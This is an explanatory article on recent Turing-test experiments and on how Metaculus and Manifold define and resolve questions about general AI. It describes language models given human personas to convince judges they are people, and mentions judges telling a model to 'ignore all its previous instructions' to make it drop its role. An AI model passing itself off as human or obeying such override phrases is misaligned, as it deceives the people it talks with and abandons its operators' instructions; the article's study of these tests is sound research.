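A judge who cannot tell the machine from the human should pick the machine as the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges pick it at a rate not significantly below 50%. The weakness of this criterion is that any machine would pass if the judges guessed at random. Eliza's low score is evidence that they did not, although some judges chose Eliza because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

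The persona raised GPT-4.5's share from 36% to 73%, so whether the model passes depends on a short piece of text that people wrote for it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do so. GPT-4o's poor result is also weak evidence about the model, because judges in an earlier study, who talked to one candidate at a time, took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. In the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, whoever provides the computer can presumably also prompt it, so the results with a persona are the relevant ones.

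A share of 73% means that the judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real person. Writing about an earlier experiment in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argued that a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score points to a faulty test. Jones and Bergen think that judges compare candidates with their own idea of a human, which a machine can match better than a particular person does. Unlike GPT-4.5, the real people had no instructions to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old, and they might have done as well if they had.

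Both views are partly right. People differ in how human they seem in a chat, so a score above 50% does not prove that the test was faulty. But it shows that the judges were looking for the wrong signs, because they would have done better by guessing.

### Whether more time helps

For the additional test, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people from Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 convinced the judges in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, while Eliza fell to 17%. LLaMa was the only language model tested in both the short and the long games, and its share among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, though a drop of this size could also be chance.

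By contrast, judges were right in 36 of 37 games in an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They talked to GPT-4-Turbo and a human for as long as they liked, about 14 minutes on average. None of the judges was an expert, since the experimenters excluded anyone from computer science or philosophy. The experimenters also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. Turing proposed comparing how often the machine and the man fool the judge, and by that measure GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, with one success against the men's 21.

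Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other machines may have passed because of short time limits. Their own data offer little support for this. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and the judge was right in all of the few games that ended within five minutes. But the judges made only one mistake about the machine, so an effect of length would be hard to detect, and people who finish early may be those who have already noticed something. The prompt seems at least as likely to explain the difference, since Temtsin and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model than the ones that passed.

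Rahimov and colleagues compared two kinds of test using the same machine, a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. When it had a human persona, judges were right 44% of the time after a two-minute chat with a single candidate, and 71% of the time in a five-minute test that let them compare the machine with a foil. The longer test also began with a quiz to remove inattentive participants, and paid both judge and foil a bonus if the judge was right. The results show that the same machine can pass an easy test and fail a harder one, but not which of the changes caused the difference. Each condition had about 30 or 40 judges.

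The bonus for foils, the human participants, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a judge cannot do well if the human on the other side is trying to look like a bot. In the online game "Human or Not?", people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. Rahimov and colleagues note that some players had pretended to be machines.

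A game's length is also a poor measure of how much questioning takes place. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a Turing test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each, while also answering another judge's questions. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that Finns would spot the machine, but a test with 36 judges could easily have missed a modest ability to do so.

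Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages with each candidate. At that pace, a two-hour interview under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules would contain about 176. None of these experiments shows how well judges would do with that many messages. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found that length had no significant effect on how well people recognised human group discussions, but its participants only read the discussions and could not follow up on a suspicious answer.

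### What good judges do differently

Most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests did not try hard to expose the machine. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges wrote something bizarre or told the candidate to ignore all its previous instructions, which can make a language model drop its role. The 1991 contest would have forbidden both methods as trickery. It is unclear whether the methods themselves work or the people who used them were better judges anyway.

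The Finnish judges relied heavily on style, which misled them. They cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments, of which two were right and 15 were wrong. ChatGPT wrote colloquial Finnish well, which the judges had not expected. Judges who looked for known limitations of language models did better, although the evidence for this is borderline.

Such mistakes suggest that people who know what current models can do would be better judges, but there is little direct evidence for this. Jones and Bergen did not find that people who claimed to know more about language models were more accurate, and neither did *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones. This is weak evidence against experts, because the participants were students and online workers who rated their own knowledge, not people who look for flaws in these models for a living.

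Expertise in the wrong subject may not help judges. Shieber recalls an experiment from the 1970s in which psychiatrists read conversations with paranoid patients and with Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients. Real paranoid patients often give evasive or irrelevant answers, so the program's failures looked like symptoms.

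Kapor expected questions about bodies, senses and emotions to expose a machine. In Jones and Bergen's tests, questions about human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because the models were trained on so many descriptions of it. Such questions may still work when the judge knows the experience well. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing. The San Diego students were also harder to fool than the Prolific workers, possibly because they could ask about life on their own campus. The rules of the bet forbid judges to know the foils, but the committee could still choose judges and foils from the same profession.

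### How far judges agree

Rathi and colleagues tested whether different people reach the same verdict about the same conversation. They showed 50 students transcripts of earlier interviews, each with one candidate. The original judges had been right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers agreed with the original judge in 68% of cases. They did not improve over the 50 transcripts each of them read, but they weren't told which verdicts were correct. AI judges were less accurate than human judges, both in this study and in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where people judged about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly and AI judges about 45%.

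The readers agreed with one another considerably more than they would have by chance. This is another reason to doubt that the three judges in the bet would err independently. However, each judge will hold a separate conversation, which should make their errors less alike than those of people who read the same transcript.

### Comparison with the terms of the bet

The following table sets the main tests beside the Kurzweil–Kapor rules.

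| Test | Length | Judges | Foils | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours per candidate | Three people, experts or not | Three per trial | Two of three judges say "human", and the median rank matches or beats that of two foils |
| Loebner contest, 1991 | About 7 minutes per candidate | Ten members of the public | Two | None; the best average rank won |
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 5 minutes | A jury | One per game | 30% of judges fooled |
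| Jones and Bergen | 5 or 15 minutes for both candidates | Students and online workers | One per game | Not significantly below 50% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; about 14 minutes on average | Members of a university, no experts | One per game | Judges wrong as often as in the man–woman game |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | 36 volunteers | One per game | Judges not significantly better than chance |

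Predictions for the bet vary widely depending on which of these experiments they are based on. If each judge had a 59% chance of calling the machine human, as GPT-5's result might suggest, the machine would pass the human-determination test in a single trial 63% of the time. If the chance were one in 37, as with GPT-4-Turbo, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. Neither figure applies directly to the bet, because judges in the experiments had to choose between two candidates, whereas a judge in the bet can mark all four as human, and the machine must also pass the rank-order test.

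In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, as future work. The Finnish games were long enough but contained few questions and had no expert judges. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines two-hour interviews with expert judges, let alone one with expert foils too. One obstacle is time, since a single trial under the rules of the bet takes 24 hours of interviews. This would also make the result less certain, because it limits the number of verdicts. Jones and Bergen had 254 verdicts on GPT-4.5 with its persona, but a session with the bet's minimum of three trials would produce only nine on its machine.

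## Metaculus: defining general AI by a list of tests

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet depends on one kind of test, but two well-known Metaculus questions about general AI require a single system to pass a Turing test and complete other tasks, such as exploring an old video game or building a model car. Both questions have been open since 2020, and people often cite the resulting dates as forecasts of AGI. The forecast date for the easier question moved later between 2025 and 2026, although AI systems improved a great deal in that time.

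### The two lists

The easier question began in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. Its author wrote that AGI is hard to define precisely, and he wanted a definition closer to established benchmarks, even if this set a "somewhat lower bar" than matching humans. Metaculus later changed the label but kept the tests, and the question is now Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), followed in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies an older version of the harder question's criteria, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves part of the February 2026 version.

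| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd questions | At least 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS solved at the first attempt |
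| Game or physical task | Learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| Integration | One unified system | One unified system |

A Winograd question tests common sense through an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out that "it" means the trophy. The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and a score of 600 in mathematics was at the 75th percentile in 2016. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, the player searches underground rooms for keys and treasure. Rewards come so rarely that programs that learn by trial and error have little to learn from. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

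The person who wrote the weak-AGI list thought a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on it, whereas the general-AI list requires only that some people can do each task.

The older version of the general-AI question also required a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject. That condition was gone by February 2026. A few errors in one subject's official answer key could have kept an otherwise perfect system from qualifying. However, removing the condition made the question easier for a machine to satisfy, and people had already been forecasting under the stricter terms. Metaculus administrators can edit any question at any time, but they are supposed to avoid changing the terms once forecasting has begun.

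### Barnett's long adversarial Turing test

The general-AI question tells the test judges to ask difficult questions and expose the machine, but it doesn't require them to be experts. Matthew Barnett wrote a separate question with much more detailed terms, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It defines its terms as follows:

- The test may take any format and include several media, as long as the participants can use natural language.
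- The test is long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is informed if all the judges and foils have an expert understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
- It is adversarial if the judges do their best to expose the AI and the foils do their best to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the foils.

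The question resolves to the date when a credible document first reports such a pass. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed and try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

Barnett's terms set strict requirements for participants but a low passing score. Half of the judges need to rank the AI above just one of the five foils. If the test used three judges and three foils, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, a machine that the judges could only rank at random would beat at least one foil in three rankings out of four. It would do so with at least two of the three judges 84% of the time, but would pass the bet's rank-order test only 56% of the time. A machine with small but detectable flaws might still do worse under Barnett's terms than under the bet's, because expert judges would know what to look for.

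In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Manifold's main market on the date of AGI also refers traders to Barnett's criteria.

### Has a system met the weak-AGI criteria?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted all of the four weak-AGI tests as met except the Atari game. According to the summary of his post in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), GPT-4.5 had met the Turing-test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd one and GPT-4 the SAT one.

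The count includes three different models, whereas the question requires one system to pass every test. This may not matter much, since newer models can presumably do what their predecessors did. But each of the three passes can also be disputed.

The claim about GPT-4.5 presumably rests on Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which judges picked it as the human in 73% of five-minute games. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a harder test. In the 2018 finals, four judges each questioned a program and a human for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest item on the list because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it.

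According to the post, an unpractised judge could also usually expose a chatbot within two minutes. Newer models have made that claim outdated, since GPT-5 convinced judges in 59% of 15-minute games. However, those judges were online workers, and the post assumes experts. A strict arbiter could therefore reject Mollick's first pass, while a lenient one could accept it because GPT-4.5 fooled well over half of its judges.

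The Winograd claim looks wrong as stated. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports a best score of 77.7% on Winogrande, the example test in the Metaculus question, and just under 90% on an older, smaller set. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023. Current models would very probably exceed 90%, but developers now seldom report Winogrande scores, so an arbiter might have to ask someone to run the test.

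GPT-4 easily reached the required score in SAT mathematics. OpenAI reported 700 points out of 800, around the 89th percentile. The harder condition to meet is that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. This limit was evidently meant to prevent a system from succeeding by practising on the exam itself. But developers now train language models on huge collections of internet text, which contain many practice exams, and OpenAI has not published the contents of GPT-4's training data. Read literally, the limit might rule out every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. The summary of Mollick's count omits all of this and gives the threshold as 75% instead of the 75th percentile.

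Mollick and his critics agree that nobody has shown a pass on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2018 a program that OpenAI had trained on this one game occasionally explored all 24 rooms, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and could do nothing else on the list. A current general model might well succeed, since GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) put the chance at about 80% that, by the end of the year, AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. If a language model did pass on Montezuma's Revenge, an arbiter would still have to decide whether it had learned the game "based on just visual inputs", because it has probably read walkthroughs.

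### The judgment hidden in "reliably" and "unified"

Neither list says how often a system must succeed to pass a Turing test "reliably". *On the Loebner Silver Prize* notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance, and the numbers bear this out. If judges cannot tell a machine from a person and simply guess, each has a 50% chance of choosing the machine as the human. The chance that it fools at least two of four judges is then

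1 − (1/2)⁴ − 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 11/16, or about 69%.

A machine as convincing as a person would thus miss the silver medal almost a third of the time. To win nine contests out of ten, it would need about a 68% chance of convincing each judge, so it would have to seem human more often than the real person did. GPT-4.5 did so in the short games. GPT-5, at 59% in the longer ones, would win about 81% of such contests, and the arbiter would have to decide whether that was reliable. The general-AI question avoids part of this problem by accepting a single demonstration, although the word "reliably" then adds little.

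The requirement of a unified system is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. Under both questions, a system is unified if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a problem, or report its progress and name objects during the game or the model assembly. This was a demanding condition in 2020, because playing games and using language required separate programs. Current models can discuss almost anything they do, so the condition no longer excludes much.

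The rule leaves unclear how much software may surround the model. A language model usually plays a video game with the help of a program that sends it pictures of the screen, stores its notes and carries out its moves. If that program also draws a map and plans a route, one arbiter might call the result a unified system and another might call it the kind of assembly that the rule forbids. Arbiters might also disagree about a model that its developer has trained further on the game.

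"Explain" is easier to apply, at least on a generous reading. The question's author states that he did not mean to add a test of introspection, which suggests that a sensible explanation is enough, even if it doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

### The silver medal that nobody could award

Metaculus also asked about the Loebner medal itself in *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened on 24 September 2021. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 27 October, 33 days after it opened.

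The likely reason is that forecasters were predicting when a contest would award a medal, and that contest no longer existed. It was last held in 2019, and according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, that edition had already dropped the judges.

"Ambiguous" is an odd label for this, because the facts were fairly clear. Metaculus now resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption or failed to cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Metaculus would probably annul the question about the medal today, but it introduced annulment only in April 2023, so in 2021 it had to use "Ambiguous" for both cases.

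The weak-AGI question remained usable after the contest ended because it refers to a test "of the type" that would win the medal. An arbiter can therefore accept an equivalent test run by someone else, but must decide what counts as equivalent, including whether five-minute chats with students will do. The narrower wording left less to judgment but became useless when the contest stopped.

### Who decides at Metaculus

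In general, only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They follow the written criteria as closely as they reasonably can. If a source disappears, they try to replace it with an equivalent one.

Under the original text of the weak-AGI question, a system can qualify through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by its developers that it meets the criteria. If anyone disputes this, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The page lists the author only as Anthony, presumably Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded Metaculus. He has to choose the experts in good faith, but he needs only one of them to agree with him, so his interpretation of "reliably" and "unified" is likely to prevail.

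In the older text of the general-AI question, a similar committee has more power. The question can be resolved by a demonstration, a developer's statement or the committee's vote, whichever comes first. The committee does not have to wait for a dispute. As the text is written, it could decide that a system qualifies even if nobody has tested whether the system can build a model car.

A developer's statement has to address the listed criteria, so announcing that it has achieved AGI would not be enough. A company that claimed to meet every criterion would have an interest in the result, and someone would still have to judge whether the claim was credible.

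These arrangements fit poorly with Metaculus' current advice to question writers. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tells them to leave little room for discretion and not to give authors or other community members the authority to resolve a question. It also says that Metaculus will normally reject a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Checking the design of a two-hour Turing test or the contents of a model's training data would take much longer, though Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions.

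Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with the authority to decide how a question resolves. It reserves councils for questions that might be among the top 1% on the site in impact, and uses them to avoid ambiguous resolutions. Members are supposed to choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may replace any who are unavailable.

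The author and his two experts resemble a council, except that the AGI questions do not name the experts as the criteria of a council question would, so forecasters cannot study their opinions in advance. The experts' decision also might not be final, because in its competition rules Metaculus reserves the final resolution of all forecasting questions to itself, "at its sole discretion".

### Why the weak-AGI date moved later

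Metaculus summarises forecasts of a date by their median, the date with half of the weighted probability before it and half after. The table shows the medians for both questions on several dates. The last row comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
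| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| Late 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median forecast date for weak AGI moved 16 months later in the eleven months to July 2026. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that by March Mollick, citing Stefan Schubert, had noticed that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in 2022. A natural explanation is that they were now predicting that nobody would bother to run the tests, rather than forecasting AI progress.

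Comments on other sites give this explanation some support. Under *Is weakly general AI already possible*, when people had GPT-4 in mind, one commenter reasoned that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when doing so would be "worthwhile". A company gains little from proving that its model can play a game from 1984. Other commenters doubted that the models could pass the tests. One thought the Loebner silver medal was still out of reach, partly because GPT-4 was so bad at board games, and another said that people underrated the difficulty of that test. Under Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader bet on no because of the Atari game and the requirement of a unified system. These comments, which predate the strongest current models, point at least as much to hard or strict criteria as to a lack of interest in testing.

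A simpler explanation is that time passed and weak AGI did not arrive. In August 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave it a 25% chance of arriving before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between these dates, the chance of arrival before 26 July 2026 was about 36%. Someone who shared the crowd's view and learned only that weak AGI had not arrived by then would rule out the earlier dates and scale up the probability of the rest. Their new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 68%, about July 2029. If more of the probability lies near the early end of each interval, the new median is closer to September 2028.

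The actual median in July 2026 was 23 August 2028, slightly earlier than either figure, so the crowd moved its date no further than the passing of time would justify, and perhaps a little less. The calculation is rough, and some of the early probability may have come from forecasts that nobody had updated. Still, a later median does not by itself show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI or about testing.

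The general-AI question fits this account. In late 2025 Metaculus forecasters put less than a 25% chance on general AI before October 2028, so little probability expired in the months that followed. This effect therefore hardly pushed the median later, and by July 2026 the median had moved about eight months earlier, as expected when AI is improving. If forecasters had mainly come to doubt that anyone would run the tests on such lists, this median should have moved later too, because nobody has much reason to make a robot assemble that particular model car either.

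No system had qualified, but this may be because none could pass the tests or because nobody had tried, and the median forecast does not distinguish between these cases. Such a list is especially vulnerable to a lack of attempts because every test must be run and passed. If each of four tests had an independent 80% chance of being run and passed by a certain date, the chance for all four would be 41%.

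The question can also resolve to a date in the past, because the resolution date is when the qualifying system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judgment comes later. Suppose someone tests a 2026 model in 2029 and finds that it meets every criterion. The answer is 2026 if "its capabilities" means the general abilities the developer described at release, but 2029 if it means success on these particular tests. A forecaster who believes that existing models already qualify should choose a past date on the first reading and a future one on the second.

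The way Metaculus combines forecasts can also move the median. It gives recent forecasts more weight, so on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them can change the result substantially. With about 1,700 forecasters, that is around 41 people, so a small group that has just read an argument about the Atari game could shift the median date. Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, but this is unlikely to matter here. By default, the first withdrawals come after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2200.

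A late resolution would also distort other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in late 2025 was about 36. If the weak-AGI question stays open for years because of its video game test, the measured interval could shrink to zero even if the speed of AI progress does not change.

### What a list is good for

Metaculus defends precise criteria by comparing them to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, at least one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two questions. Its writing guidelines recommend a test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which is whether someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively that the criteria were or were not met. "Will there be AGI?" fails this test,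 but "Will a system explore all 24 rooms?" comes much closer to passing.

Lists also let people argue about the terms before the result is known. In 2023 *On the Loebner Silver Prize* explained which criterion its author thought hardest and why, so forecasters could take that into account. A panel that meets after the event may have good reasons for its decision, but forecasters cannot read them in advance. The tests on the weak-AGI list have hardly changed in six years, so forecasts from 2020 and 2026 are about nearly the same thing. That would not be true if the question left the meaning of "AGI" to current usage.

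The label is the weakest part of this defence, because a system could satisfy the general-AI list without being what most readers would call AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on this possibility. It resolves once the Metaculus question does, according to whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the successful system AGI. Only seven traders had taken part, and they put the chance that the criteria will prove too weak at 76%.

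Putting all the tests into one question also loses information, because it gives a single date for the whole list. The Metaculus guidelines suggest a series of specific questions for vague subjects. If the weak-AGI list had been four questions, people could now see which ones had resolved yes and which still depended on an exam limit or an Atari game.

A newer list, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores each ability separately. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scored 100% would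 be AGI. The paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

The score shows progress that a pass-or-fail list would miss, and it shows where a system falls short. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories. Failing a single test, such as an old video game, does not block the result. The equal weights are open to dispute, though, and someone who thinks learning from experience is the core of intelligence will not accept a system that scores 90% without it as general AI.

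Hendrycks and colleagues describe many of the tasks in general terms instead of tying them to one fixed dataset. This protects the list from outdated or leaked tests, but a new model has no score until someone selects suitable problems and marks the answers. A prediction market that resolves yes at 95%, for instance, would have to name who does this, because two competent scorers could easily differ by a few points.

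## Manifold: AGI markets settled by moderators, creators and polls

Metaculus writes lists of tests for AGI so that its staff have less to decide. Manifold, a play-money prediction site, instead lets anyone create a market, and the creator normally decides how it resolves. In the site's launch post, co-founder James Grugett contrasted this with existing markets, which concentrated on objective criteria.

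Manifold's play money is called mana, or M. New users get M1,000 free, and nobody can turn it into cash. Manifold tells creators they are free to use their judgment, so people can also bet on subjective questions, such as whether the creator will enjoy something. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional cases.

Grugett has defended the arrangement by saying that nobody has to take part. A trader who dislikes a creator's decisions can stop betting in that creator's markets. This is a reasonable check on a creator who resolves a market every week, but it works less well for AGI, because traders may not find out how a creator decides until the 2040s.

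Moderators offer little further protection. Under Manifold's moderator guide, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", they may comment but not change the resolution. Almost any reading of "AGI" is defensible, so if the creator is still around to resolve the market, their decision is close to final.

### The series whose creator left

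A Manifold user called RemNi created markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, covering nearly every year up to 2048. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, attracted 341 traders. Its description defines AGI as AI that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a human can. Among other things, the AI must learn quickly and from experience. The market resolves yes if someone creates such a system and announces it publicly before the deadline.

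The description of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* contains no test for AGI. The market's creator, RemNi, evidently wrote an early comment explaining that they had not found a list of criteria that seemed right and planned to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. RemNi later deleted their account. Manifold keeps a deleted user's markets open, so hundreds of people were left holding bets without an arbiter.

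Around March 2025 Daniel Reeves, a moderator who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, asked the traders what to do. He proposed that the series copy "AGI When?", a market on passing a demanding Turing test in which experts question the candidates for hours. He thought anything less than AGI was unlikely to pass. "AGI When?" was also the best-known AGI market on the site, since it supplies the date for the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page.

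Reeves disclosed that he was betting heavily on no in RemNi's markets. He was also considering another definition, the "drop-in remote worker", which he expected to be harder for an AI to meet and so better for his bets. He joked that his bias was to choose the Turing test, so that nobody could accuse him of bias. The disclosure let traders discount his advice. But a moderator anxious to look fair can also choose badly, and many traders did not want the Turing test.

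One of them had put mana into the series because he did not consider the Turing test a good criterion. He had assumed that the market would resolve yes only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another asked why the criteria should change just because the creator had left. Reeves replied that nobody wanted to change them, only to define phrases such as "learns quickly" more precisely. He thought the description was clear only in the sense that AI clearly did not meet it yet.

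Other traders criticized the test itself. One argued that judges who knew the weaknesses of recent models would ask trick questions that many humans would also fail. Another pointed out that the big laboratories try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test of deception would resolve a year or two late. A critic of the remote-worker definition argued that an AI could replace a programmer on one project without learning from experience, which RemNi's description requires.

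The traders were right that copying "AGI When?" would have changed their bets. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of meeting RemNi's description by some deadline and a 15% chance of passing the Turing test. Someone who paid M95 for shares that pay M100 if the market resolves no would hold shares worth M85 after the switch, even with no news about AI. Keeping the description would not have removed this risk, because whoever resolved the markets would still have had to interpret it. RemNi's plan to follow the general consensus would also have let its meaning change over time.

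On 2 November 2025 a moderator called Stralor edited the 2027 market to make Reeves's own AGI market its "baseline". If Reeves's market resolves no for the year in question and every earlier year, the 2027 market resolves no too. If it resolves yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

A yes in RemNi's market therefore requires two decisions. Suppose AGI has arrived, Reeves's market has a 90% chance of resolving yes, and the moderators then have an 80% chance of agreeing. RemNi's market would resolve yes 72% of the time. If AGI has not arrived and the chances of a mistaken yes are 10% and 20%, it would wrongly resolve yes 2% of the time. These figures assume the two decisions are independent, which they would not quite be, but requiring both makes false yeses less likely and false noes more likely. The rule also gives the first decision to someone who was betting heavily on no,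 and nobody reviews that decision if it is no.

The 2026 market would have been easy to settle under the same rule. Its price had fallen to 1.1% before the deadline, and hardly anyone expected Reeves or the moderators to find that AGI had arrived by the end of 2025. It is unclear which moderator resolved it and whether anyone had to interpret RemNi's description to do so.

Markets on later years may be harder to settle. In February 2026 a trader on the 2027 market posted a Nature article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence. But the market stood at 3% that year, so its traders evidently expected the arbiters to set a higher bar than the article did. Earlier, when someone asked why the price had fallen, one trader answered that the creator was gone and that the moderators would be "predictably more conservative". Another attributed the fall to fading hype about new models.

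Three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that trade on Manifold under a shared account also took the strict view, commenting that they were not AGI because they could not learn from their mistakes without writing notes to themselves. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but the human traders had argued about the same condition, learning from experience.

### Reeves's drop-in remote worker

Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* now serves as the baseline market. Reeves wanted a definition that could not lead to a yes on a technicality. He noted that people once thought playing chess at grandmaster level would require AGI, and that he had thought the same about explaining jokes. He took his standard from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AI systems that a company could take on much as it hires a remote worker.

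Reeves explains the standard in a list of questions and answers, which he extends as traders ask for more:

- Passing a long adversarial Turing test is not enough, because a system might stay coherent for hours without being able to plan over weeks or months. It is not necessary either, because AGI might fail by refusing to lie or by being too clever.
- The system need not be available to the public, but Reeves will lean towards disbelieving a company that claims to have one.
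- A system that is both slower and more expensive than a human does not count. One that is cheaper but slower, or faster but more expensive, counts if it would commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring a person.
- Each answer covers exactly one year, so AGI in 2027 would not also make 2028 a yes.
- The market will probably resolve like other AGI markets, but Reeves does not want their definitions to force him into a bad decision.

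In the comments he went further, saying that anyone hiring a remote worker should prefer the AI, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons for choosing a person. Humans would keep an advantage only as rare, very expensive stars or as barely literate workers who cost very little. He had not settled how good the AI must be, a choice that could move the date by years. At one point he suggested the level of a typical college-educated native speaker in a rich country. Later he pointed to a Google DeepMind paper that defines competent, expert and virtuoso AI as at least as good as 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, respectively.

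One trader offered a more checkable list, which he got from the model Claude 3.7. Its criteria included completing at least 90% of assigned tasks and working in at least three fields. Reeves asked whether they could avoid so much detail by looking at what bosses prefer. An advantage over a Turing test is that nobody has to organise anything, since companies hire people all the time. But nobody can directly observe the preference Reeves has in mind. Companies may keep human staff because the law requires it or because reorganising takes years, so the arbiter would have to work out what they would do without those constraints.

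The condition about cost also affects RemNi's 2027 market. An AI that could do everything a person can, but more slowly and at ten times the price, would fit RemNi's description but not Reeves's. Under the rule of November 2025, a no in Reeves's market would also settle the 2027 market as no. The 2027 market therefore uses Reeves's definition, at least for a no, although traders in the series had objected to importing a different one.

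Reeves trades in his own market. He promises to be open about his reasoning, to listen to good-faith objections and to "outsource the final decision if needed". One trader still sold his shares because he thought people should not bet where the result depends on a judgment call. Reeves pointed to the promise in reply, but conceded that traders are "still trusting me on what 'if needed' means". He did not name anyone who would make the decision in his place. Metaculus gives the author of its weak-AGI question less control over when others step in, because any dispute triggers a vote.

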